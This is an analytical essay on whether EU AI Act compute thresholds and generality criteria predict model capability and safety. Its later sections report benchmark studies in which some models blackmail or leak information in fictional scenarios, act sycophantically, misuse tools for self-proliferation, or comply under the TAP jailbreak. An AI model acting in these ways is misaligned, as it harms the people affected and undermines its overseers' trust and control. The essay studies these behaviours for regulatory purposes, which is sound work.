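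The systemic-risk category also covers a narrower range of compute than the sample, in which models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as models at the 5th. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only about 50 times the EU threshold. When compute varies less, it explains less of the difference between models. The effect of additional compute may also shrink as models get larger. In the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 in the smaller half, though each estimate is based on 61 models. A threshold can therefore separate most very large models from most small ones, but it gives little information about how two models above it compare.

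Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but this figure doesn't measure how well compute ranks models, so it needn't contradict the findings above. They took the top-scoring model of an early period, Llama 2 70B, and of a late one, GPT-4.5, and split each model's predicted score into the parts due to compute, shared progress, the developer and the individual model. The result also relies on a figure of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, about eight times Epoch's figure for Grok 4. The GPT-4.5 figure probably comes from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose estimates Mertens and colleagues call very uncertain. Compute remained the main source of frontier progress when they left out that site's figures, but doing so also excluded the largest closed models.

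### A higher score with a twenty-fourth of the compute

Burden and colleagues give scores for two models on opposite sides of the EU threshold. Each score is the task difficulty at which a model fails half the time, averaged over several kinds of comprehension and reasoning. Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, scores 3.73, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which is below it, scores 4.13. DeepSeek made this small model by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on answers from R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model.

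The figures usually given for Qwen2.5-14B are 14.7 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (14.7 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama used about 24 times as much. (The study's own chart of ability against compute is no help here. Its axis labels stop at 10^22, far below what the formula gives for either model.)

The legal count leaves out a parent model's compute, but including it wouldn't change the result. R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, whose training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP according to DeepSeek's report, as cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Adding this brings the total to 4.9 × 10^24, about half the threshold. To reach the threshold, the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use more than one and a half times V3's training compute. Even if Qwen had used twice as many tokens, the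 total would be only 6.5 × 10^24.

Within each family, larger models score higher. The distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters score 2.85, 3.68, 4.13 and 4.40, and the Llama models rise from 1.61 at one billion parameters to 3.73 at 405 billion. This pattern does not hold between families. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scores almost the same as the largest Llama model, which is nearly sixty times its size.

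The small distilled model may still be worse at some tasks, because the scores don't measure stored knowledge. A model with 405 billion parameters can store far more facts, including some that matter for certain hazards. The small model also reasons at length before it answers, so it uses more compute per answer than its size suggests. But a regulator who treated Llama's reasoning scores as a ceiling for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would have been wrong.

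### What the operation count leaves out

A token of spam adds as much to training compute as a token of careful exposition. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from early 2026, gives data quality as a leading explanation for why developers keep getting more from the same compute. Companies have moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic text chosen for the skills they want. Microsoft, whose Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic text, has one of the highest efficiencies in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, about 60 times that of small developers. Better data may be part of the reason.

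Training compute is an especially poor predictor for distilled models, because their training data contains what another model has already learned. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation mostly brings small models closer to the models they learn from, and doesn't by itself make the most advanced models more capable.

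Post-training also changes how training compute relates to capability. The EU's cumulative count includes post-training operations, but a given number of operations can improve a model far more in post-training than in pre-training. Epoch's piece lists a 2023 estimate that single post-training improvements usually had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. A 2025 estimate in the same list puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests.

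How a model is used after training is a further source of error. A user can let it reason for longer, sample many answers and keep the best, or connect it to software tools. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the EU threshold and the now revoked American order attached no obligation to compute used in this way. He suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length. He gives no measurement for that example, so it doesn't show how large the problem is. If our eleventh model fails to break in after one quick attempt, that may be poor evidence of what it could do with a thousand attempts, and its training compute is the same in both cases.

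### A fixed threshold and a moving ability

These improvements compound. If an ability takes C₀ operations to reach today and the compute needed falls by a factor of k every year, it will take C₀ / k^t operations after t years. For an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, three years at k = 3 reduce the requirement 27-fold, to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At k = 6, they reduce it 216-fold, to 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the Commission's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models.

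Models trained with the threshold amount of compute also become more capable each year. A developer that uses exactly 10^25 FLOP in the third year gets a model as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start if k is 3, or 2.2 × 10^27 if k is 6. If ten models from 2023 couldn't break into networks, that is therefore poor evidence that a model from 2026 can't, even one with the same training compute. If the older models could break in, that would be better evidence that the new one can too, since efficiency gains give little reason to expect it to have lost the ability.

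Estimates of k vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and their main method gave an estimate of 6. When they instead tracked the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, their estimates ranged from 2 to 400. Epoch's opinion piece estimates about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is near the top of the range, while Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6.

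| Yearly factor k | Fall over three years | Compute then needed for what once took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4-fold | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach holds the data and the model's size fixed, which excludes gains from better data and distillation. MIRI looks at the least compute any model has needed to reach a level others had already reached, so its estimate includes gains from imitating earlier models as well as from new methods. A regulator should care about all these gains, because they change what a model at the threshold can do. But a rate of 60 times a year can hardly last, because after three years an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would need about a twentieth of the compute that trained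 GPT-2 in 2019. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running open models and gets about 3 times a year, though that measures efficiency in use more than in training.

A single value of k may be the wrong description. Mertens and colleagues found a shared gain of 7.5-fold between their first and last periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, but all of it came between the first period and the second. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and to a better balance between parameters and data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues at larger scales, k is larger for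 big models than for small ones. But the estimate for 10^23 FLOP is extrapolated from experiments of at most 10^18, and 10^25 is a hundred times larger again.

### Models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, at 2.65 compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. The gap is about what the most advanced models gained in a year, and by their conversion it corresponds to completing software tasks that take people about eight times as long. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI itself considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model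 from Anthropic.

Among other models above the threshold, capability also partly tracks training compute. The table combines capability scores from Ho and colleagues with compute estimates from Epoch AI, including those in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. All the models except GPT-4 reason at length before answering.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
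| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2.65 |

Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5 but scores slightly lower. The five models' scores follow the order of their release dates exactly, but not the order of their training compute. With only five models this could easily be luck, but it fits what we would expect from drift.

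The compute figures are also rough. Epoch AI estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute from Anthropic's hint that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which allows anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative because the figure depends on how much larger the model probably was than an earlier one. If analysts assume that a company's more expensive model used more compute, their estimates can't be independent evidence that more compute makes better models.

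Neither the developers nor Epoch AI appear to have published compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch's list of publications, *Our latest work*, includes a November 2026 test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on real office tasks, but no compute estimates among its entries for that month or early December. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model it describes as "probably Mythos 5", another Anthropic system.

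These models were almost certainly trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but nobody outside the companies can check whether compute still predicts capability among them. The best cross-developer regression covers models only up to March 2025, and it excludes reasoning models because Mertens and colleagues had no data on the compute those models use while reasoning. Applying its results to a model from late 2026 assumes that compute still predicts capability after a large change in how developers train and run their models.

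### Hooker's critique and the reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her case, the relation between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic (risk doesn't reliably rise with compute), and much of what a model can do depends on how people use it after training. Later evidence supports her on stability, since drift alone changes what 10^25 FLOP can produce. It also supports her on monotonicity when the models compared come from different companies or different years, but within a family trained to one recipe, the larger model is nearly always more capable. However, her claim is about risk, and the tests above measure only ability.

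Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this and still want to keep them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the usual reasons. Large training runs need power and buildings that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. A developer can also estimate a run's compute before it starts, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. No other measure gives a regulator as much information so early, and defenders mostly want to use compute to choose which models to examine first.

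That is a good argument against abolishing thresholds, but it doesn't justify inferring from ten tested models that an eleventh is safe. The best early measure can still be a poor predictor, and by the time ten models have test results, the eleventh may be available for testing too.

Some defenders of the threshold would revise it. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who studied the EU threshold, recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. A tenfold increase would offset about two years of drift if k is 3, and about fifteen months if k is 6. Regular increases could keep the threshold close to one level of ability if regulators knew k well enough to set them correctly. But the increases wouldn't narrow the differences in efficiency between models that reach the threshold in the same month.

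## What generality predicts about a model

The EU's systemic-risk category includes only models that are general-purpose as well as powerful, and generality might support inferences that training compute doesn't. If the eleventh model can draft contracts, translate Finnish and debug software, it seems more likely to have picked up some skill at breaking into networks than a model that only forecasts the weather.

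"General" has more than one meaning, though. Article 3(63) requires breadth, meaning that one model does many things competently. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that in psychology, general intelligence means that abilities are correlated, not that there are many of them. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. This is a fact about a population, and it could hold even if every member were bad at everything. Breadth gives some reason to expect that a model with a hundred abilities has another, but how much reason depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated.

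Most providers will decide whether a model is legally general-purpose by using a proxy, either recital 98's billion parameters or the guidelines' combination of 10^23 FLOP and type of output, rather than by measuring breadth or correlation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the guidelines leave "significant generality" undefined.

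### Scoring generality

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Burden and colleagues tried to measure breadth directly. They started from a list of 14 abilities that earlier researchers had adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human intelligence, and kept four domains. "Attention and search" is finding the items in a stream of information that meet a criterion. "Comprehension and compositional expression" is understanding and producing meaningful material. "Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction" is generalising from examples or instructions. The fourth is quantitative and logical reasoning.

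Burden and colleagues accept that other researchers might reasonably choose different abilities. Planning and social interaction are on the longer list but not among the four chosen. A model could therefore count as general-purpose without anyone testing abilities that a long network intrusion or an elaborate fraud would need.

The test questions come from ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a collection of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands. For example, a question might demand little attention but a lot of mathematics.

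To score a model on one ability, evaluators group the questions by how much of that ability they demand, and drop any question that demands more of another ability. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model that got 60% of questions right at level 4 and 40% at level 5 would score about 4.5.

The study also proposes tying the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 10^l could solve a task at level l. At level 3, that would be about one person in a thousand. Confirming level 5 directly would take about 100,000 participants, so evaluators would have to extrapolate from easier questions.

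The last step combines the four scores. An arithmetic mean lets high scores offset low ones. Geometric and harmonic means penalise an uneven profile, the harmonic mean more heavily. A model that scored 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth would have an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5.

Burden and colleagues tried all three means on fifteen models. A model's three means usually differed by less than 0.1, because most of the models were about equally good in every domain. Moving the cut-off made much more difference than changing the mean. The counts below are the same for all three means.

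| Cut-off | Models that count as general-purpose | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 of 15 | |
| 3.5 | 8 of 15 | None |
| 4.0 | 4 of 15 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.2 90B and the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen drop out |
| 4.5 | 1 of 15 | Only OpenAI's o1 remains |

The study describes a cutoff of 4.0 as a good fit with regulatory expectations and gives GPT-4o as an example of a model that meets it, but GPT-4o's score in the study is 3.90. Llama 3.1 405B also scores below 4.0, so it wouldn't count as general-purpose even though it is above the systemic-risk threshold, while the much smaller distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters would.

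Although the scores largely reflect what the models can do, the boundary is a choice. No model has an arithmetic mean between 2.85 and 3.63, so any cut-off in that gap picks out the same eight models. The gap is weak evidence of a natural boundary, because there are gaps of about the same width between 0.90 and 1.61 and between 4.44 and 5.33, and some gaps were likely with only fifteen models from three families. Generality, like the length of a polymer, seems to have no natural cut-off. Burden and colleagues leave the cut-off to the authorities and recommend recalibrating it as models improve, which means a model could lose its status without changing.

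The choice of mean matters more for what we can infer about a new member. With a cut-off of 4.0 on the arithmetic mean, the model scoring 5, 5, 5 and 1 would qualify, so membership wouldn't guarantee competence in any particular domain. A rule requiring at least 4.0 in every domain would guarantee competence in all four.

The Commission's criterion guarantees less than either rule. Llama 3.2 11B meets the criterion because it generates text and has roughly seven times the required compute. It builds on an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. But it scores 2.63, below every cut-off in the table.

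### Whether abilities rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed a single underlying ability, g. Researchers now look for the same pattern in language models with factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis. Both methods estimate how much of the variation in test scores a single combined score could explain. If that share were 100%, a model's result on one test would determine its results on all the others. With ten unrelated tests and a large sample, the share would be about 10%.

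*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one strong factor, as did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and Krakauer. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The figures for Burnell's study come from the review of this research in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

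| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | The HELM benchmark suite | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor, 66% of the variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, 90% |

Burnell's three factors are correlated with each other, so the disagreement over whether there are one or three factors is smaller than it looks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to unmet preconditions for factor analysis, such as having tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

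The common factor looks stronger in language models than in people, for whom Ilić and Gignac say it explains 40–50% of the variance in test scores. They warn that the tests they gave the models resembled one another more than human test batteries do, which may have inflated the result. Sampling models from several years can also inflate it, because newer models are better at nearly everything, and two abilities would therefore correlate even if they were unrelated among models of the same age. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each test's scores, the leading component still explained 77% of the variance.

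One ability is therefore evidence for another, and the correlations give a rough idea of how strong. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. For an ordinary linear prediction, the share of the typical error that remains after learning one of two scores is

remaining error = √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation. Epoch's figures are rank correlations, so the formula only approximates here, but it gives about 61% for tests in the same category and 73% for tests in different ones. Knowing how well a model does in one field thus removes about a quarter of the error in predicting how well it does in another.

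To get that benefit, a regulator has to know a model's general score, and classifying the model as general-purpose doesn't provide one. The ten models' failures to break into networks would be better evidence about the eleventh if its general score were about the same as theirs, and much weaker evidence if its score were far higher.

It also matters why the abilities correlate. Krakauer distinguishes the correlation from a single capacity that might cause it. The correlation could also arise solely because developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. In that case, it would last only as long as developers behaved alike, and a company that trained hard for one skill could break it.

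The correlation may be weakening, though the evidence is slight. On four tests, Krakauer's leading component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. With so few, even random scores would produce a large leading component.

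Once Krakauer removes the common factor, most correlations between the tests turn negative, averaging −0.24. He treats these as trade-offs, but most of the effect is probably arithmetic. Because his five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, the remainders of each model's five scores must sum to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one test forces lower ones elsewhere. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be close to −0.25. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53).

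### Uneven profiles

Two models with the same general score can have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a smaller component alongside general capability, though its statistical significance is borderline. This component distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks (working through many steps, often with software tools) but weaker at vision and mathematics. Breaking into a network is an agentic task, so a general score could understate the danger from such a model.

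The difference between text and images is larger. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models text and image versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. Overall scores correlated strongly (0.86) with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. But scores on one test, which asks for the missing piece of a visual pattern, barely correlated with that average (0.09). On a spatial memory task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them. With only ten models in the sample, adding a few more could change either correlation a good deal, but an evaluator who tested only text would have missed the weakness with images.

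Models with uneven profiles can still support generalisation if they are all uneven in the same way. If every model were good at language and bad at planning, ten of them would be decent evidence about an eleventh. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found roughly this pattern. The systems it assessed differed in overall level, but their profiles had much the same shape, strong in language and factual memory and weak in planning and in tracking objects out of view. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports marked differences both between one model's abilities and between models on the same ability. The two findings are compatible because models can differ widely in level and still be strongest and weakest at the same things.

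Shared weaknesses are a poor basis for a lasting safety claim. Developers who want better agents have good reason to train models to plan, and the first to succeed would have a model that no longer shared the others' weakness at planning.

### A text model and an image generator

The Commission's criterion groups some very different models together. For example, a text model trained with 10^24 FLOP and an image generator trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP could both meet it. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) likewise lists GPT-4 and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion as foundation models.

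The scoring procedure from the Joint Research Centre study might well separate them. It tests each model in the type of output its developers built it to produce, so the image generator would have to show logical reasoning in pictures.

Suppose evaluators have tested only the text model. Their findings would have the following bearing on the image generator.

| Finding about the text model | Bearing on the image generator |
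|---|---|
| It can't break into a network | None. The image generator almost certainly can't either, but only because it produces nothing except pictures |
| It refuses to write sexual material about real people | Very little. Refusal depends on what each developer trained and filtered |
| It invents convincing falsehoods about real people | A reason to check for fake photographs, though the ability and the harm are different |
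| It sometimes reproduces copyrighted works | A good reason to test for the same fault, since both models learned from large collections of other people's work |
| Further training can remove its refusals | A good reason to expect the same, if outsiders can obtain the weights |

Most findings that carry over from one general-purpose model to another give a reason to run a test rather than a prediction of its result. The findings that carry over most strongly also depend more on how developers made the two models than on how general the models are. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) call self-supervision perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models, because it gives a model an internal representation that it can use for tasks nobody trained it on. However, the legal definition doesn't require self-supervision.

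*A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) argues that "general-purpose AI" is a legal construct that had little presence in research before the Act, and that the category may never have been coherent. The category's legal origin doesn't count against it, just as the arbitrary cut-off didn't count against "tall buildings". But the text model and the image generator give the objection some support, because if the members of a category share few hazards, few safety findings about one will apply to another. Two text models would share far more hazards, so "text model" would then be a better basis for generalising than "general-purpose".

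### Testing a product without an intended purpose

Generality may even make safety findings harder to extend. EU product-safety law ties tests to what a product is for, and Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain ground. Manufacturers have to follow the standard EN 15382:2018 for geotextiles sold for roads and EN 13361:2018 for those sold for dams. Purpose also matters in consumer law. A French court once cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres too tall for the competitions the buyer wanted it for.

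The draft AI Act that Boine and Rolnick examined in 2023 took the same approach to high-risk systems. It required tests suited to a system's intended purpose, and no more than that purpose made necessary. GPT-3, released in 2020, had no intended purpose, so nobody could tell from the rule which tests would be enough.

Wang and colleagues explain that a defined task gives evaluators a clear target, limits the inputs they have to cover, and lets other evaluators repeat the test. If a program sorts job applications, for example, evaluators can hold back 1,000 past applications with known outcomes. The program's error rate on these fairly estimates its error rate on the next thousand, provided similar people apply. Nobody can draw a comparable sample for a general-purpose model, because customers keep finding new uses for it. Evaluators test broad capabilities instead, but Wang and colleagues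 consider the link between those tests and real tasks "often quite tenuous". Customers also change a model's behaviour through prompts and further training.

A finding that one general-purpose model is safe therefore covers only the uses that evaluators tried, and however many they tried, an untested use could still be harmful. Extending the finding to another model requires an inference from tested to untested uses as well as from one model to the other, and the other model's customers may use it quite differently. Untested uses are less of a problem for findings of danger, because one successful break-in is enough to show that a model can break into at least one network.

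Narrower categories predict a system's hazards better. Wang and colleagues observe that systems for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help to make decisions about people, and so raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency. A general-purpose model can do the same work, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code, and each use has different hazards. These uses have little in common beyond the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, which Wang and colleagues regard as poor proxies for harm.

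Defenders of model-level testing can reply that evaluators don't need a list of uses if they test for the abilities that a hazard requires. For example, to break into a well-defended network without human help, a model must find a weakness and exploit it. If it can't do this even with good tools and many attempts, evaluators can set aside all the harmful uses that require this ability, including ones nobody has thought of.

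Burden and colleagues provide some evidence that abilities can predict results on new tasks. A statistical model trained on an AI model's ADeLe results can use a new question's demand levels to estimate the AI model's chance of answering correctly. Given one question that the AI model gets right and one that it gets wrong, this predictor gives the first a higher chance of success at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is good support for testing by capability, although benchmark questions are tidier than a real network. But the predictor has to learn from each AI model's own results, so it can't replace tests of a model that nobody has examined.

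The reply works best for hazards that require a rare ability, such as designing a biological weapon. Many other harms require little ability. A model that fails at school arithmetic can still write a false accusation against a named person, and whether that hurts anyone depends on who asks for it and where they publish it.

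## Whether safety findings recur across models

Compute and generality are indirect reasons to expect one model to resemble another. A more direct approach is to give many models the same safety test and compare their scores. If forty models from a dozen companies scored about the same, an untested model probably would too, even if nobody could explain why.

How much the scores vary and whether compute explains the variation are separate questions. If every tested model refuses between 50% and 55% of harmful requests, a regulator can predict the next model's refusal rate quite well, even if compute has nothing to do with the small differences. If the rates range from 1% to 100%, the regulator needs to know what explains the differences, and compute helps only if it explains at least some of them.

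### Safety scores that follow compute

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made an early comparison of this kind with 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it. For the 21 models whose training compute they knew or could estimate, they also correlated the safety scores with compute. A higher safety score always means safer in their figures, so a negative correlation means that models with more capability or training compute tend to score worse on safety.

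| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is morally wrong (ETHICS) | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Resisting automated jailbreaks (TAP) | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Not just agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | −66.8% | −66.8% |
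| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks they studied rose closely with capability. The title refers to the danger that a company trains a larger model, sees its "safety" score rise and advertises this as safety research. A strong correlation does, however, help predict an untested model's score. By the error formula used earlier for pairs of benchmarks, knowing a model's compute removes about 42% of the typical error in predicting its ETHICS score, but only about 3% for its resistance to TAP, a jailbreak method in which one language model keeps rewriting a forbidden request until another complies.

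Strong negative correlations between compute and safety are as informative as strong positive ones. Knowing a model's training compute removes about 59% of the error in predicting how much knowledge useful for biological weapons it contains, and models trained with more compute contain more of it. A regulator can therefore predict this danger from compute with more confidence than they can predict any of the good qualities in the table.

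Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of moral conduct don't. This is plausible because a model can recognise blackmail as wrong and still commit it. But they warn against relying on the distinction without measuring. In their own results, sycophancy rose closely in line with compute, even though agreeing with the user is a tendency rather than a skill.

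Whether a property looks predictable can depend on the formula used to measure it. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The correlation between chat models' calibration and their accuracy was only 20.1% on one measure of calibration error, but 95.5% on the Brier score, which people also use to measure calibration. The second figure is higher because the Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration.

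These correlations cover a wide range of model sizes, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters upwards. Llama 3 70B, one of the most capable models in the sample, took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the usual formula, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. As with general knowledge, we should expect weaker correlations above the threshold, where compute varies less.

### Similar knowledge, different conduct

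Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 41 models from 12 organisations. They measured general knowledge with two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. They also recorded 100 decisions per model in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information. Finally, they sent each model 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreaks.

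Models with similar knowledge behaved very differently. Among the more knowledgeable ones, the share of decisions that avoided both blackmail and leaking ranged from 1% to 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had about the same knowledge score, but they avoided both in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. Across the 40 models with usable results, the correlation between knowledge and good conduct in these scenarios was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.22, so it could plausibly be zero. For jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.34.

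A model's developer was much more informative. After Wang, Han and colleagues controlled for knowledge, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and more than half for jailbreaks. They also checked whether each developer's more knowledgeable models were safer; positive figures in the table mean that they were.

| Developer | Models | Blackmail and leaking | Jailbreaks |
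|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

Any one row is weak evidence. Four models in random order will come out perfectly reversed once in 24 tries on average, and there are twelve opportunities in the table for a striking result to arise by chance. Taken together, the rows do not support a rule that, across developers, more capable models are safer or more dangerous.

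The study is exploratory. Independent researchers ran it and planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, the comparison of developers uses only 33 models, and the two knowledge tests can miss differences in how well models act as agents. Still, other work is consistent with its findings. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe choices in agentic tasks, and *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites the MASK benchmark, on which honesty did not correlate with capability. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), safety scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the group's average would be almost useless for predicting a new model's score if we knew only that the model belonged to that group.

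Knowing the developer helps, but developers change their methods. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in Google's Gemini models on a scale where higher is worse. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash (1.94 against 1.71), as the 2024 correlations would suggest. In generation 3.0 the order reversed, with Pro at 1.46 and Flash at 1.53. Pro's score changed more between generations than it differed from Flash's in either one, so a finding about an older Gemini model could mislead someone assessing a newer one.

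Larger models are not always safer, even within a family. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that safety improved steadily with size in the DeepSeek and Qwen-3 families, but it also reports that beyond some level of capability, models can become over-eager to help and treat a harmful question as if it had a legitimate scientific purpose. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which some properties get worse with scale, some improve, and many stay flat or give conflicting results. Most of those studies compare two to five sizes or mix different families, and many stop at 70 billion parameters, so they offer little direct evidence about the largest models.

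### Findings that do recur

Some safety measures vary much less across models than planning ability does. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models, from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, on plans for robots. The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%. The study's "safety intention" score, meant to capture whether a model builds safety into its plans, ranged only from 37.6% to 56.9%. Larger models looked safer overall mainly because more of their plans could be carried out.

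Model size explains little about safety intention, but the finding generalises fairly well. A guess of 47% for a nineteenth open model would probably be within about ten points. That guess would be based on the narrow range of results, not on a causal link with compute, so the pattern would be no more lasting than the models' shared weakness at planning.

Models can also share a weakness even when their overall scores differ. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the share of safe responses ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but none of the six best models gave safe responses most of the time on tests of privacy and impersonation. *PropensityBench* likewise found that models were consistently more inclined to misuse tools in cybersecurity and self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves or gaining resources) than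 in the other areas it tested. These results are a good reason to test a new model for the same weaknesses, though they don't predict its overall score.

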